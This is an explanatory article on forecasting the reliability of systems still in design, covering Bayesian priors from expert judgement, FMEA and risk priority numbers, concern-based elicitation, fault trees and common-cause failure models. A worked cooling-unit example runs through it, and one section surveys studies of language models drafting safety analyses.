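# Expert judgement in reliability models for systems that have not yet been built

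## What a reliability forecast must do before a system exists

Reliability engineering studies how often technical systems fail and in what ways, and much of it relies on records of past failures. A team still choosing between two pumps, or an agency deciding whether to buy an aircraft that exists only as drawings, needs a forecast before such records exist for its system. Engineers make one by combining data from older equipment with expert judgement. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) uses this term for any structured way of obtaining knowledge from experts. The survey appeared in *Statistical Science* with comments from other specialists, and together they cover most of the difficulties of forecasting during design.

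### Reliability, failure rate and failure mode

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time. The standards body ASTM defines it similarly. A reliability figure applies only to the conditions and time stated with it. A pump with a reliability of 0.99 over a month in clean water will have a lower reliability over a year, or over a month in gritty water.

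The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. When λ is constant, the probability of running for a time t without failure is

R(t) = exp(−λt),

and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. A pump with a rate of 0.0001 failures per hour has an MTBF of 10,000 hours and a probability of exp(−0.1), about 0.905, of running 1,000 hours without failing. Its chance of reaching 10,000 hours is only exp(−1), or 37%, so the MTBF is not a lifetime that a buyer can count on.

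Real failure rates change with age. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the "bathtub curve" that engineers have found across many kinds of equipment. The rate starts high and falls over the first weeks or months. It then stays roughly level for most of the useful life, where the constant-rate formula applies, and climbs again as parts wear out.

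A failure mode is a way that a part or function can fail. A pump can fail to start, leak, or lose pressure as a seal wears, and each mode has its own causes and remedy. NIST recommends modelling each mode separately because two modes in the same part can follow different patterns over time and respond differently to heat or load.

An example is a cooling unit, not yet built, with two pumps and one controller. Either pump can carry the whole load, and the controller starts and stops them. The unit stops cooling if the controller fails or if both pumps are out of action at once.

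Bedford and colleagues, following international standards, divide the life of a system into five phases. In concept and definition, engineers set the requirements and compare rough designs. In design and development, they specify the system in detail, then build, test and refine it, sometimes adjusting the specification as they go. In manufacturing and installation, they focus on controlling production and may run field trials at the end. The fourth phase is operation and maintenance, and the last is disposal, when the owner may scrap the system or reuse parts of it. Engineers can properly measure reliability only during operation. By then the detailed design has limited how reliable the system can be, and poor manufacture, use and maintenance usually keep it below that limit.

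### Why tests cannot supply the number in time

Suppose a team wants to demonstrate by trial that an item works at least 999 times in 1,000. If the trials are independent and the true reliability is R, all n of them succeed with probability R^n. For 95% confidence the team needs an n so large that an item with a reliability of just 0.999 would get through at most 5% of the time:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

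Demonstrating 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, a figure that the Python library `reliability` also returns. An item that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test, and even an item ten times less likely to fail would pass only about 74% of the time.

Even at a lower confidence level, demonstrating high reliability can take too many tests. In *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (1968), Benedict of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory considered expensive, specially designed devices that had no history and could fire only once, so any item tested was no longer available for flight. He calculated that demonstrating 99.9% reliability at 70% confidence would take about 1,200 destructive tests, which would often cost too much. A more affordable programme of five tests, all successful, supports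 a claim of only 80% reliability at 67% confidence.

The same problem applies to equipment that runs continuously, where testing is measured in hours. If the failure rate is constant, demonstrating a given MTBF with 95% confidence requires running for about three times that MTBF without a failure, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. If the cooling unit's controller must have an MTBF of 100,000 hours, the team needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years on one controller or one year on 34 controllers.

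Good products seldom fail, so engineers testing them collect few of the failures that would show how good they are, a problem NIST calls the paradox of reliability analysis. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many failures the engineers see. NIST considers a test in which 5 of 10 units fail more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. Engineers can provoke failures with extra heat, voltage or load, but they then need a model to translate the results back to normal use.

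The design keeps changing during development, so results from a pump tested in March are weaker evidence about the unit once the team has replaced the seal in April. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, describe the same difficulty in defence equipment, where repairs, upgrades and life-extension programmes produce successive variants, and cost, time or treaty restrictions seldom permit full testing of each. Practitioners therefore borrow data from other systems. Fenton and Neil (2006), in *Comment*, point out that such data often come from a mixture of machines or from uncontrolled conditions, and that the resulting decisions can be "a black art" based on unstated assumptions. They recommend Bayesian methods largely because people must state their assumptions to use them.

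### Bayes' rule and a worked update

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new data arrive. For an unknown quantity θ and data y,

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) × p(θ).

The prior, p(θ), is the team's probability distribution for θ before seeing the data, y. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of those data for each possible value of θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, p(θ | y), which is the team's distribution for θ after seeing the data.

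Let the unknown be the failure rate λ of a pump. If the rate is constant, the likelihood of n failures in t hours is proportional to λ^n exp(−λt). A convenient prior is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. The product of the two is proportional to λ^(a+n−1) exp(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b, so the posterior mean is

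(a + n) / (b + t).

Engineers can read the prior as an imaginary test record of a failures in b hours. Suppose a team judges that its knowledge of a pump is equivalent to seeing 2 failures in 20,000 hours, a mean rate of 0.0001 per hour. Prototypes then run for 5,000 hours and fail once. The posterior mean is 3/25,000, or 0.00012 per hour, whereas the test data alone would have given 0.0002. The posterior mean stays close to the prior mean because the test supplied only a fifth of the combined 25,000 hours. If the engineers had claimed knowledge equivalent to 20 failures in 200,000 hours, the same test would have moved the mean to only 0.000102. A team that overestimates its knowledge will set b too high and be slow to notice from test results that its estimate is wrong.

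Where earlier tests on an equivalent system exist, NIST advises using the number of failures as a and the test hours as b, with both scaled down if the engineers only partly trust the data. Otherwise, a group of engineers can agree on an MTBF that they think the system is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and a low value that they are 95% sure it will exceed. In NIST's example, the group chooses 600 and 250 hours, which gives a = 2.863 and b = 1,522 hours. These estimates sound fairly definite, but they carry the same weight as about nine weeks of test running with fewer than three failures.

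NIST warns that the prior may be wrong, that customers may refuse to accept it, and that in most applications nobody will ever have the data to validate it. The method is still in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) includes a prior probability that the software already meets its reliability target. An assessor gives this probability after considering the evidence from before operation and the rigour of development. According to the paper, such evidence need not lead to a single correct value.

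The pump calculation also separates two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who knew λ exactly still could not predict when a pump will fail. Specialists call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about λ itself, which the gamma distribution describes, is epistemic. Testing reduces only epistemic uncertainty. The one failure in 5,000 hours reduces the standard deviation of the distribution for λ from 71% of its mean to 58%.

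Bedford and colleagues hold that the boundary between chance variation and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, since epistemic uncertainty is whatever the modeller intends to revise by learning. If some pumps fail early because of a bad batch of seals, one modeller may treat this as chance variation, while another may add the batch to the model as an unknown to learn about. Uncertainty about which seal the team will choose fits neither category.

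### Design as a control process

Bedford and colleagues argue that a design project is more like a control process than a textbook estimation problem, in which the unknown stays fixed while the statistician gathers data about it. A design team compares forecast reliability with the requirement, changes the design if the forecast falls short, and forecasts again, much as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off. But a thermostat measures the actual temperature, whereas designers can get operating data only where the phases of the life cycle overlap. Most of the feedback during design therefore consists of experts' judgements about what would happen under different decisions.

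Suppose the forecast for the cooling unit attributes most of the expected failures to the single controller, so the team adds a manual override. The forecast was useful, but nobody will ever be able to check it because the unit it described, without the override, will never run.

Much of the formal practice of expert judgement comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of accidents at installations such as nuclear plants. Analysts in that field usually ask experts about precisely defined events. Bedford and colleagues find this much harder during design, because later decisions will change both the system and how it is used. They write reliability as a function of the choices made in design, production, usage, maintenance and subsequent changes. Experts therefore spend more of their effort working out what could go wrong and what might be done about it.

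Under the control view, some modelling that looks inconsistent is also acceptable. A team may assume a constant failure rate for a pump early on and later use a rising rate to plan the pump's maintenance. Bedford and colleagues see no contradiction if the team knew from the start that it would set the maintenance intervals to keep the rate roughly constant. In their account, a project fails when a series of early decisions leaves no feasible design.

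Bedford and colleagues argue that probabilities let a team combine different kinds of data and set priorities. For the cooling unit this seems right, since a team can't tell from a list of failure modes alone whether to spend the money on better seals or a second controller. Some engineers doubt that the probabilities are worth having. Bedford and colleagues cite the reliability engineer Patrick O'Connor, who has criticised statistical reliability work as a numbers game, and a school of thought that equates reliability with avoiding failure modes. They sympathise with the second view, because finding and removing the important modes does make a system more reliable. They also concede that prediction in early design is so difficult that teams tend to give reliability little weight when they trade cost against function.

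### Building the model, and who does it

Bedford and colleagues describe three phases of modelling, which can take place at any point in the life cycle. In the structuring phase, the team decides which failures to include and how they combine, often using a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of failure modes with their causes and effects. The team then enters the first numbers, usually a mixture of expert estimates and data from similar equipment. In the revision phase, experts judge how relevant new test and operating results are. For example, a pump failure caused by a wiring mistake in the test rig may have little bearing on pumps in service. The team may also need to revise the structure, because Bayes' rule adjusts only the quantities already in the model and cannot add a failure mode that everyone overlooked.

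Forecasting reliability involves three separate roles. The decision-maker is responsible for the problem and approves the final decision. Experts give their own assessments of the events in question. The analyst chooses the experts and the questions, and determines how to combine the answers. Separating the roles makes it easier to see whose opinion produced which number, which matters when, for example, a pump's designer has an interest in a favourable one. Separation also costs money, and some Bayesian schemes make it less clear by requiring the analyst to supply a prior or to model the experts' errors, so the analyst needs detailed knowledge of the experts.

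Fenton and Neil add that the expert is often the customer, who may have years of experience with similar products from several suppliers. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agree. They report that in some teams of customers and suppliers, some members held back information, while other teams shared it freely because everyone wanted a useful model.

### Projects with no way back to the designers

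A control process needs a feedback loop, which some projects lack. Koehler, a statistician at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had worked mostly on weapons and on facilities that take many years to build (*Comment*, 2006). Many such projects follow a "waterfall", in which each phase ends before the next begins. By the time the system enters service, the design team has often dispersed and taken much of its unwritten knowledge with it. Nobody is then left who could use operating experience to change the design.

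According to Koehler, analysts who use expert judgement may have to track how knowledge of a system changes as the system passes from one group to another. For example, when an army moves an old weapon from front-line troops to support units, the amount of testing and the relevant reliability concerns may both change. Operators may also use a system in ways its designers never assumed, which Koehler calls "forward casting". In effect, they change a requirement years after the design was finished, sometimes without records that explain why the system was designed as it was. Analysts then typically rely on judgement to predict what will happen, because they have no quantitative model.

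Bedford and colleagues accept the point and acknowledge a bias toward closed-loop projects, which they put down to the variety of systems they had studied in aerospace, rail and shipping. They add that the same break can occur in commercial systems when regulations or markets change, or when a company outsources work. An operator's years of failure records may then no longer fit the questions it needs to answer.

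## Drawing out the ways a new design can fail

Every later step of a reliability forecast depends on the list of failure modes. Engineers commonly draw up this list in three ways, which Bedford and colleagues distinguish by their starting point. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team works upward from single parts or functions to the whole system. In a fault tree, the team starts from one system failure and works down to its causes. In a hazard analysis, the team applies a prescribed set of keywords to each operation.

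### Filling in an FMEA

A group of experts usually completes the FMEA table with the help of a facilitator. They first agree on the boundary of the equipment and list the parts or functions inside it. For each one, they write down every failure mode they can think of, with its cause and its effect on the rest of the system. They note which existing features or checks would prevent or reveal the failure, score the mode, and decide who should do what about it. After a design change, they score the mode again. A design FMEA covers the product, while a process FMEA covers the steps of making it, such as fitting a pump's seal.

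Three rows for a pump in the cooling unit might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the unit | Existing check | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | Bearing seizes while the pump stands idle | No cooling if the other pump is out of action | Monthly start test | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Leaks | Grit scratches the seal | Coolant runs low | Weekly inspection | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
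| Loses pressure | Seal wears with age | Weaker cooling until the other pump takes over | Pressure alarm | 4 | 6 | 2 | 48 |

Teams commonly score severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how likely the failure is. A high detection score means the failure will probably go unnoticed until it does harm. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), then works through the failure modes from the highest RPN down.

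Critics object to multiplying the scores because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank categories without measuring the distance between them. An effect scored 8 is worse than one scored 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. In the table, the leak ranks just ahead of the failure to start, by 100 to 96. If the start failure's severity category had been numbered 9 instead of 8, its product would be 108 and the order would reverse, without any change in what the experts believed about the pump.

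Very different problems can also have the same product. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) lists experts' scores for a radiotherapy planning system. Staff misunderstanding their procedures or training scored 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detection, while a user importing an outdated treatment plan scored 6, 2 and 6, so both products are 72. A team can also halve a product by improving an inspection enough to lower the detection score from 4 to 2, even though the part will fail just as often.

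Newer guidance avoids the arithmetic or makes it optional. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the German carmakers' association VDA replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. In that table, scores of 9, 8 and 1 get a high priority and scores of 6, 2 and 6 a low one. The 2018 edition of the general international standard, IEC 60812, still describes the RPN, but as one of several options. Another is a criticality matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. The action priority table still rests on judgement, because the committee that wrote it decided in advance which combinations matter most, but anyone who disagrees can identify the specific entry they dispute.

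### Searching with guide words

The best-known keyword method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which came out of the chemical industry. The team states what should happen in each section of a plant, then combines that intention with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For the pipe that leaves a pump, "no flow" and "less flow" give failure modes already in the table above. "Reverse flow" gives a new one, in which the non-return valve behind the idle pump sticks open and the running pump pushes water backward through it instead of around the cooling circuit. An engineer filling in the FMEA row for the running pump could easily miss this, because that pump is working perfectly.

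Guide words make a team consider deviations that nobody would have volunteered, but they can also narrow the team's thinking. In *Elicitation of Structured Engineering Judgement to Inform a Focussed FMEA*, Walls, Quigley and Balderstone see this risk in any method that makes engineers choose from prepared lists of causes, modes and effects. They prefer to let engineers explain a problem in their own words and to classify it afterwards.

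### Asking engineers what worries them

Walls and colleagues developed this approach in Reliability Enhancement Methodology and Modelling (REMM), a British aerospace project funded by industry and the Department of Trade and Industry. *Reliability enhancement methodology and modelling* (Marshall, Walls and Jones, 2002) reports that customers had begun to write contracts that made suppliers pay for unreliability. The Ministry of Defence also wanted a "reliability case", evidence that a product would meet its requirements. One aim of the project was to get designers to think about what might go wrong.

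Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) should already have been drawing out the ways a new design can fail, but critics in the aerospace industry complained that companies did it too late for the results to reach the designers. Bedford and colleagues could not say how widely the complaint applies, since they knew of no scientific survey of how well these methods work in practice. They cited evidence that engineers use the methods effectively on space systems, and anecdotes of other industries that remain "accountants of failure modes".

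REMM treats the engineers as a population to sample. A facilitator who understands both the procedure and the design first lists the domains of knowledge relevant to the product, such as its functions, parts, technology, manufacture, use and maintenance. The facilitator then lists the engineers who know each domain and picks at least one from each. Some overlap is welcome because problems often arise where two domains meet. If two people can't share the facilitator's job, nobody else will notice that a domain such as maintenance is missing, so the facilitator must be able to justify each choice.

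Before the first interview, the facilitator explains how the answers will be used. Engineers need to be told that a probability describes what they know about the design and is not a score for how much they know. The facilitator also asks for "concerns" so that engineers don't feel judged. A designer who has to list a design's faults may feel accused, particularly in a company that looks for someone to blame. Talking about concerns lets the designer identify the root of a problem and suggest what to do about it.

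The facilitator then interviews people individually, for about an hour each. The lead and systems engineers go first, because their broad view helps the facilitator understand later answers. The electronic, mechanical and software designers follow, and then the specialists in areas such as heat, vibration or manufacture. Each interview works through the design in sections, which can be the proposed changes for a variant of an older product, or the functions or parts for a novel one. The facilitator also asks about weaknesses that the new design has inherited.

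The facilitator records the answers on a concern map, a diagram on a wall or screen that both people can see. Suppose the cooling unit's mechanical designer says the new pump seal is a worry. When the facilitator asks why, the designer explains that the supplier has tested the seal only in clean water, and that they expect grit to scratch it and cause a leak. Further questions bring out the possibility that the seal material might swell in the coolant and stop the pump from starting. The map now shows two specific concerns in place of the original vague one, each linked to a class of fault and the reasoning behind it. The designer then marks on a line the probability that each concern will cause a fault in use if nobody corrects it, with a separate line for each concern so that the first answer is less likely to influence the next. At the end, the facilitator asks whether the breakdown missed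 anything, and the designer checks the record.

Several engineers will often raise the same concern. If the designer gives the gritty-water problem a probability of 0.4 and a maintenance engineer gives it 0.6, counting both would add one expected fault to the forecast, although each expects only about half of one. Concerns that predict the same failure from different causes must stay separate, such as a production engineer's fear that the seal will leak because assemblers fit it crooked. The facilitator sorts out the overlaps and takes them to a group session, where the engineers correct the list and try to agree on probabilities or ranges. If they can't agree, the disagreement stays on record so that analysts can run the forecast with each estimate.

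The same people repeat the exercise as the design develops. They revise their earlier probabilities and split broad concerns into detailed ones, and test results begin to show which concerns were justified. The list of concerns is also the input to a statistical model of how many faults to expect.

### The military jet

Walls and colleagues describe one industrial application in some detail. A company was developing an electrical power management system for a military jet from its earlier systems for a military helicopter and a civil airliner. It had previously worked entirely to requirements the customer prescribed, but this time it had more freedom to design its own reliability programme and no numerical reliability target to support. It used the engineers' concerns to decide what to analyse and test.

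The company's reliability analyst changed the procedure considerably. To save time, the analyst dropped the individual interviews and held only group sessions. The analyst divided the experts into several groups, with no engineer in the same group as their line manager. The groups used drawings and models to prompt discussion and recorded their concerns in tables. In a further session, participants rated the main concerns for probability and severity on five-point scales. The company called this a "focussed FMEA" because it recorded the output on standard FMEA sheets. For each main concern, engineers planned analysis or tests to find out whether the problem was real, and changed the design if it was.

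The company said it spent less effort on analysis and testing, though it could not say how much less. It also reported that manufacturing and test engineers had taken responsibility for problems early in the design, and that everyone involved understood the product better. It rewrote its procedures to include the method. It believed its solutions were now more likely to work, but Walls and colleagues point out that only evidence from testing and use could confirm this, and that none existed yet.

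They write that all the evidence for the method as a whole was "anecdotal", and that too few companies had tried it for the data to support much analysis. They had tried to measure how comfortable the participants were, how the number and type of concerns compared with those from established methods, and how many of the problems found in testing had been on the list. They give no figure for the last of these, which matters most for a forecast. The jet project is also weak evidence for the individual interviews, because it left them out.

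### A full table or a focused search

Walls and colleagues liken a full FMEA to a census of everything that could go wrong, and their own method to a sample. Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues report in *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* that FMEAs with more than 1,500 failure modes are not uncommon and can cost millions of dollars in labour. A full FMEA can also become mere record-keeping when a company assigns it to one person. Engineers who start from their concerns instead set priorities as they go, and can mix design and manufacturing problems that a standard table would separate.

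Engineers who decide for themselves how to go through the design may overlook something important, as Walls and colleagues acknowledge. Going through the design piece by piece reduces this risk. Comparing the list of concerns with later failures also helps, but too late for the first system. A full table makes some omissions easy to spot. If the row for the non-return valve is blank, a reviewer can see the gap, whereas a list of concerns looks the same whether the engineers judged the valve to be sound or never thought about it.

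Even a full table misses some failures. Bedford and colleagues note that an FMEA, unlike a fault tree, cannot accommodate a failure with more than one cause. For example, the cooling unit stops if both pumps are out of action, but no row for a single pump describes that. For a variant of a familiar product, where most of the uncertainty lies in the changes, the focused search seems the better use of engineers' time. The case for a full table is stronger for a novel system, or one whose failure could kill people, at least for the critical functions. A team can also combine the two by interviewing first and then checking the concerns against a parts list.

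### Drafts from language models

A language model can fill in an FMEA table in minutes, which could greatly reduce the work of listing the ways a design can fail. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, including 29 on FMEA and 10 on fault trees. Studies that relied mainly on prompting reported that the models' drafts were useful but missed rare hazards, included generic or duplicate entries and proposed weak remedies.

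One of the more informative comparisons with engineers is Nair and colleagues' study of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based system that automatically outlines organs and tumours on a patient's scan and plans the radiotherapy. Experts had already published two failure analyses of the system, the second listing 290 failure modes. Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers each chose one of four language models, among them ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked it for failure modes that the earlier analyses had missed. Each wrote their own prompts, and some supplied the user manual.

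The models produced 190 candidates. The team threw out 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones, even though specialists had already examined the system twice. The experts then scored these without looking at the models' scores. Only three had an RPN above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. In all three, people assume that a colleague or the software has checked the treatment plan, or nobody has the job of checking it. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that this could happen, although they had safeguards against it.

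The models were much worse at ranking. Their average RPN was 110, against 36 from the experts, though some of that gap may come from the procedure, because the team kept the higher score when duplicates differed. The order of the failure modes is better evidence. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53, which means that the models and the experts agreed on which of two modes was riskier about 53% of the time. They call this "only modest agreement", but random ordering would give about 50%.

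The team removed any failure mode that the earlier analyses already contained, so the results don't show how many of the experts' 290 modes the models would have missed. The team also didn't have a second group of engineers repeat the search without a model, and another afternoon of human discussion might have turned up new failure modes too.

Lynch and colleagues, at IBM, measured omissions, but only for the first step of an FMEA. They held back about a tenth of a library of 714 expert analyses for testing. Given a short description such as "Electrical Submersible Pump", language models had to list the components that could fail. Without examples, the best model found under 18% of the components on the experts' lists. With 15 examples from similar equipment it found about 60%, and pooling several models' answers raised this to 67%. An analysis based on the pooled list would still omit a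 third of the components, along with all their failure modes. The models, Llama 3, Mixtral and Flan-UL2, were old by 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

More recent models still had trouble judging risk. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from a set of 3,000 industrial hazard analyses of cars that accelerate or apply torque unintentionally. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular traffic situation was 0.20 out of 1. They also rated severity, exposure and the driver's ability to keep control, which a lookup table in the car-safety standard ISO 26262 converts into a risk class. Of the hazards that engineers had placed in a safety class, the models put 41% into the category that needs only ordinary quality management when they wrote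 out their reasoning first, and 15% when they didn't. Nair's models had instead rated risks too high, so a team can't correct for such errors simply by scaling every score down.

A draft can also read well but be wrong. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared worksheets from four models with an expert's. The models' wording scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

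There is less to report on fault trees. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (Shentu and Trapp, 2026) leaves the analysis to the engineer and uses a model to suggest further causes for an existing tree. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, has a model first extract a system's functions, components and failure modes for an analyst to correct. Software then builds the tree by fixed rules. Kim and colleagues propose checking this tree against an expert's by comparing the smallest combinations of events that cause the failure, since trees that look different can mean the same thing. They had not yet run that comparison on real nuclear cases.

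The order of work probably matters as much as the choice of model. Walls and colleagues warn that prepared lists can narrow engineers' thinking, and a fluent table of 200 failure modes handed out before the first interview could do the same. Nair's team brought in the models after the experts had finished their own analyses, which is the safer order.

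## Building and calculating a fault tree

Some failure modes stop a system on their own and others only in combination, so a list of them is not enough to calculate the probability that the whole system will fail. Engineers work out the combinations with a fault tree, a logic diagram that traces one system failure, called the top event, down to basic events. A basic event is a failure that the team assigns a probability to and does not break down further.

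### From the top event down

The team begins by defining the top event. "The cooling unit fails" is too vague, because it could include a small leak that can wait until next week. "The unit stops cooling at some point in 200 hours of running" is better, since it fixes the function and the time. The analyst then asks what could bring this about directly, and repeats the question for each answer. For the cooling unit, the result is a small tree:

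- Unit stops cooling (OR gate)
  - Controller fails
  - Both pumps are out of action (AND gate)
    - Pump 1 fails
    - Pump 2 fails

The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens. The event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

A pump with a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour has a probability of about 0.02 of failing within 200 hours. Suppose the team puts the controller's probability at 0.001. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one part makes the failure of another no more likely, the probability at the AND gate is the product

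0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

At the OR gate, the unit keeps cooling only if neither of the two events happens, so the probability that it stops is

1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0004) ≈ 0.0014,

or about one run in 700. The controller accounts for more than two-thirds of this, so a manual override looks like a better purchase than a third pump.

This calculation also assumes that an idle pump is as likely to fail as a running one, and that nobody repairs a pump during the 200 hours. If a technician could always repair a pump within 10 hours, the second pump would have to fail before the first was repaired, and the probability of losing both would drop from 0.0004 to about 0.00004.

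### Minimal cut sets

Working upward gate by gate gives a wrong answer when the same basic event appears in more than one place. Analysts therefore first reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event leaves a group that no longer does. The cooling unit has two minimal cut sets: failure of the controller, and failure of both pumps.

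The reduction uses Boolean algebra, in which a plus sign means "or" and multiplication means "and". Suppose both pumps run off one power supply, and let E stand for its failure. Pump 1 is out of action if it fails or loses power, which is P1 + E, and pump 2 likewise. Both are out of action if

(P1 + E)(P2 + E) = P1P2 + P1E + P2E + E = P1P2 + E.

E "and" E is E. The two middle terms drop out because a power failure stops both pumps whether or not one of them has also failed. If the probability of a power failure is 0.0005, the chance of losing both pumps is about 0.0004 + 0.0005, or 0.0009. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities at the AND gate would get 0.0205 × 0.0205, or about 0.0004, which would be right only if each pump had its own power supply.

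Kim and colleagues would compare minimal cut sets to check a generated tree against an expert's. In an example from the University of Nottingham's teaching slides *Fault Tree Analysis*, two trees with different gates have the same two minimal cut sets.

Adding up the probabilities of the cut sets counts some outcomes twice. For the cooling unit the error is less than one in a million, but it can be large when failures are likely. If the controller had a failure probability of 0.7 and each pump 0.6, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.36 = 1.06, which is impossible for a probability. Large models can have subtler errors. *Can We Trust PSA?*, an article on the probabilistic safety assessments that nuclear plants rely on, compared calculation methods and found that the minimal cut set technique gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

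### When both pumps fail for the same reason

The figure of 0.0014 depends heavily on the pumps failing independently. But the same grit can scratch both seals, or the same technician can fit both crooked. When several components fail from one cause, it is called a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that such a failure can defeat the purpose of having a spare. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because nobody had separated their control cables.

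*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) distinguishes the root cause of a common cause failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. For example, sand in a pipe can be the root cause when two valves fail, and the valves are coupled because they are similar and sit in the same stretch of pipe. Engineers can filter out the sand or move one of the valves, but when the root cause is the weather, they can only change the coupling. Using two different types of equipment also weakens the coupling, although technicians then get less practice on each type and may make more mistakes.

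A team that can name the shared cause can put it in the tree as a basic event, like the power supply above. Hauge and colleagues describe several emergency shutdown valves on an oil and gas installation that closed too slowly during a fire. Investigators found that all of them drew hydraulic power from one unit, which staff had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. The event had first looked like a common-cause failure of the valves, but an analyst should ideally model the hydraulic unit separately.

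Many shared causes are too numerous or too obscure to list. For these, engineers commonly use the beta-factor model, which came out of the nuclear industry in the mid-1970s. The beta factor, β, is the probability that a component's failure has a shared cause, given that the component has failed. If p is a pump's total probability of failure, then

probability of a shared failure = βp,
probability of an independent failure = (1 − β)p.

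In the tree, each pump's basic event becomes an OR gate over its own independent failure and the shared one, as PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*, a software manual, explains. The algebra is the same as for the power supply. With β = 0.1, the three minimal cut sets give

0.001 + (0.1 × 0.02) + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.000324 ≈ 0.0033.

The forecast has more than doubled, and 60% of it now comes from one event that was not in the tree before. The manual override is also no longer the obvious improvement, because the shared pump failure is twice as likely as a controller failure.

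| β | Both pumps fail from a shared cause | Both pumps fail separately | Unit stops cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00040 | 0.0014 |
| 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.00036 | 0.0024 |
| 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.00032 | 0.0033 |
| 0.30 | 0.0060 | 0.00020 | 0.0072 |

A third identical pump would do little good under this model. The chance of three separate failures is tiny, but the shared failure keeps its probability of 0.002, so the total only falls from 0.0033 to 0.0030. This is partly a fault of the model. Grit might well ruin two pumps and leave the third working, but the model treats every shared failure as one that disables the whole group, however large, as Zitrou (2006) points out in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*.

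More elaborate models allow for this. The multiple Greek letter model adds a second factor, γ, the probability that a shared failure of at least two pumps also disables the third. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the probability that all three fail from one cause is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the unit's total drops to about 0.0020. The third pump is now worth considering, but only because somebody judged γ to be 0.5. The alpha-factor model instead uses the proportions of failure events that involve one, two, three or more components, which analysts can estimate from event counts alone. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it in its standard plant models.

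### Judging the beta factor without data

With these numbers, a team would expect one shared pump failure in 500 runs, or 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years of operation. A design team can't wait that long, and even countries with many reactors have too few events of their own. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how nuclear organisations pool their records for this reason. Where records are missing or too expensive to obtain, experts have to estimate the dependence between failures. In *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) found extensive guidance on asking experts about single quantities but very little on asking how quantities depend on each other.

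One answer is to ask engineers about the design instead of the number. In the Unified Partial Method, which Zitrou described in 2006 as the most widely used approach in the British nuclear industry, an analyst rates a system on eight defences against shared failures. Written criteria describe five levels for each defence, from A, the weakest, to E. Every level has a fixed score, and β is the sum of the eight scores divided by 50,000. Zitrou works through the ratings for a system of three identical components:

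| Defence | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | A | 1,750 |
| Separation | B | 580 |
| Environmental control | C | 100 |
| Operator interaction | D | 40 |
| Understanding of the system | D | 25 |
| Analysis of the design | D | 25 |
| Safety culture | D | 20 |
| Environmental testing | D | 15 |

The scores add up to 2,555, so β = 0.051. If the cooling unit had the same ratings, its probability of failure would be about 0.0024.

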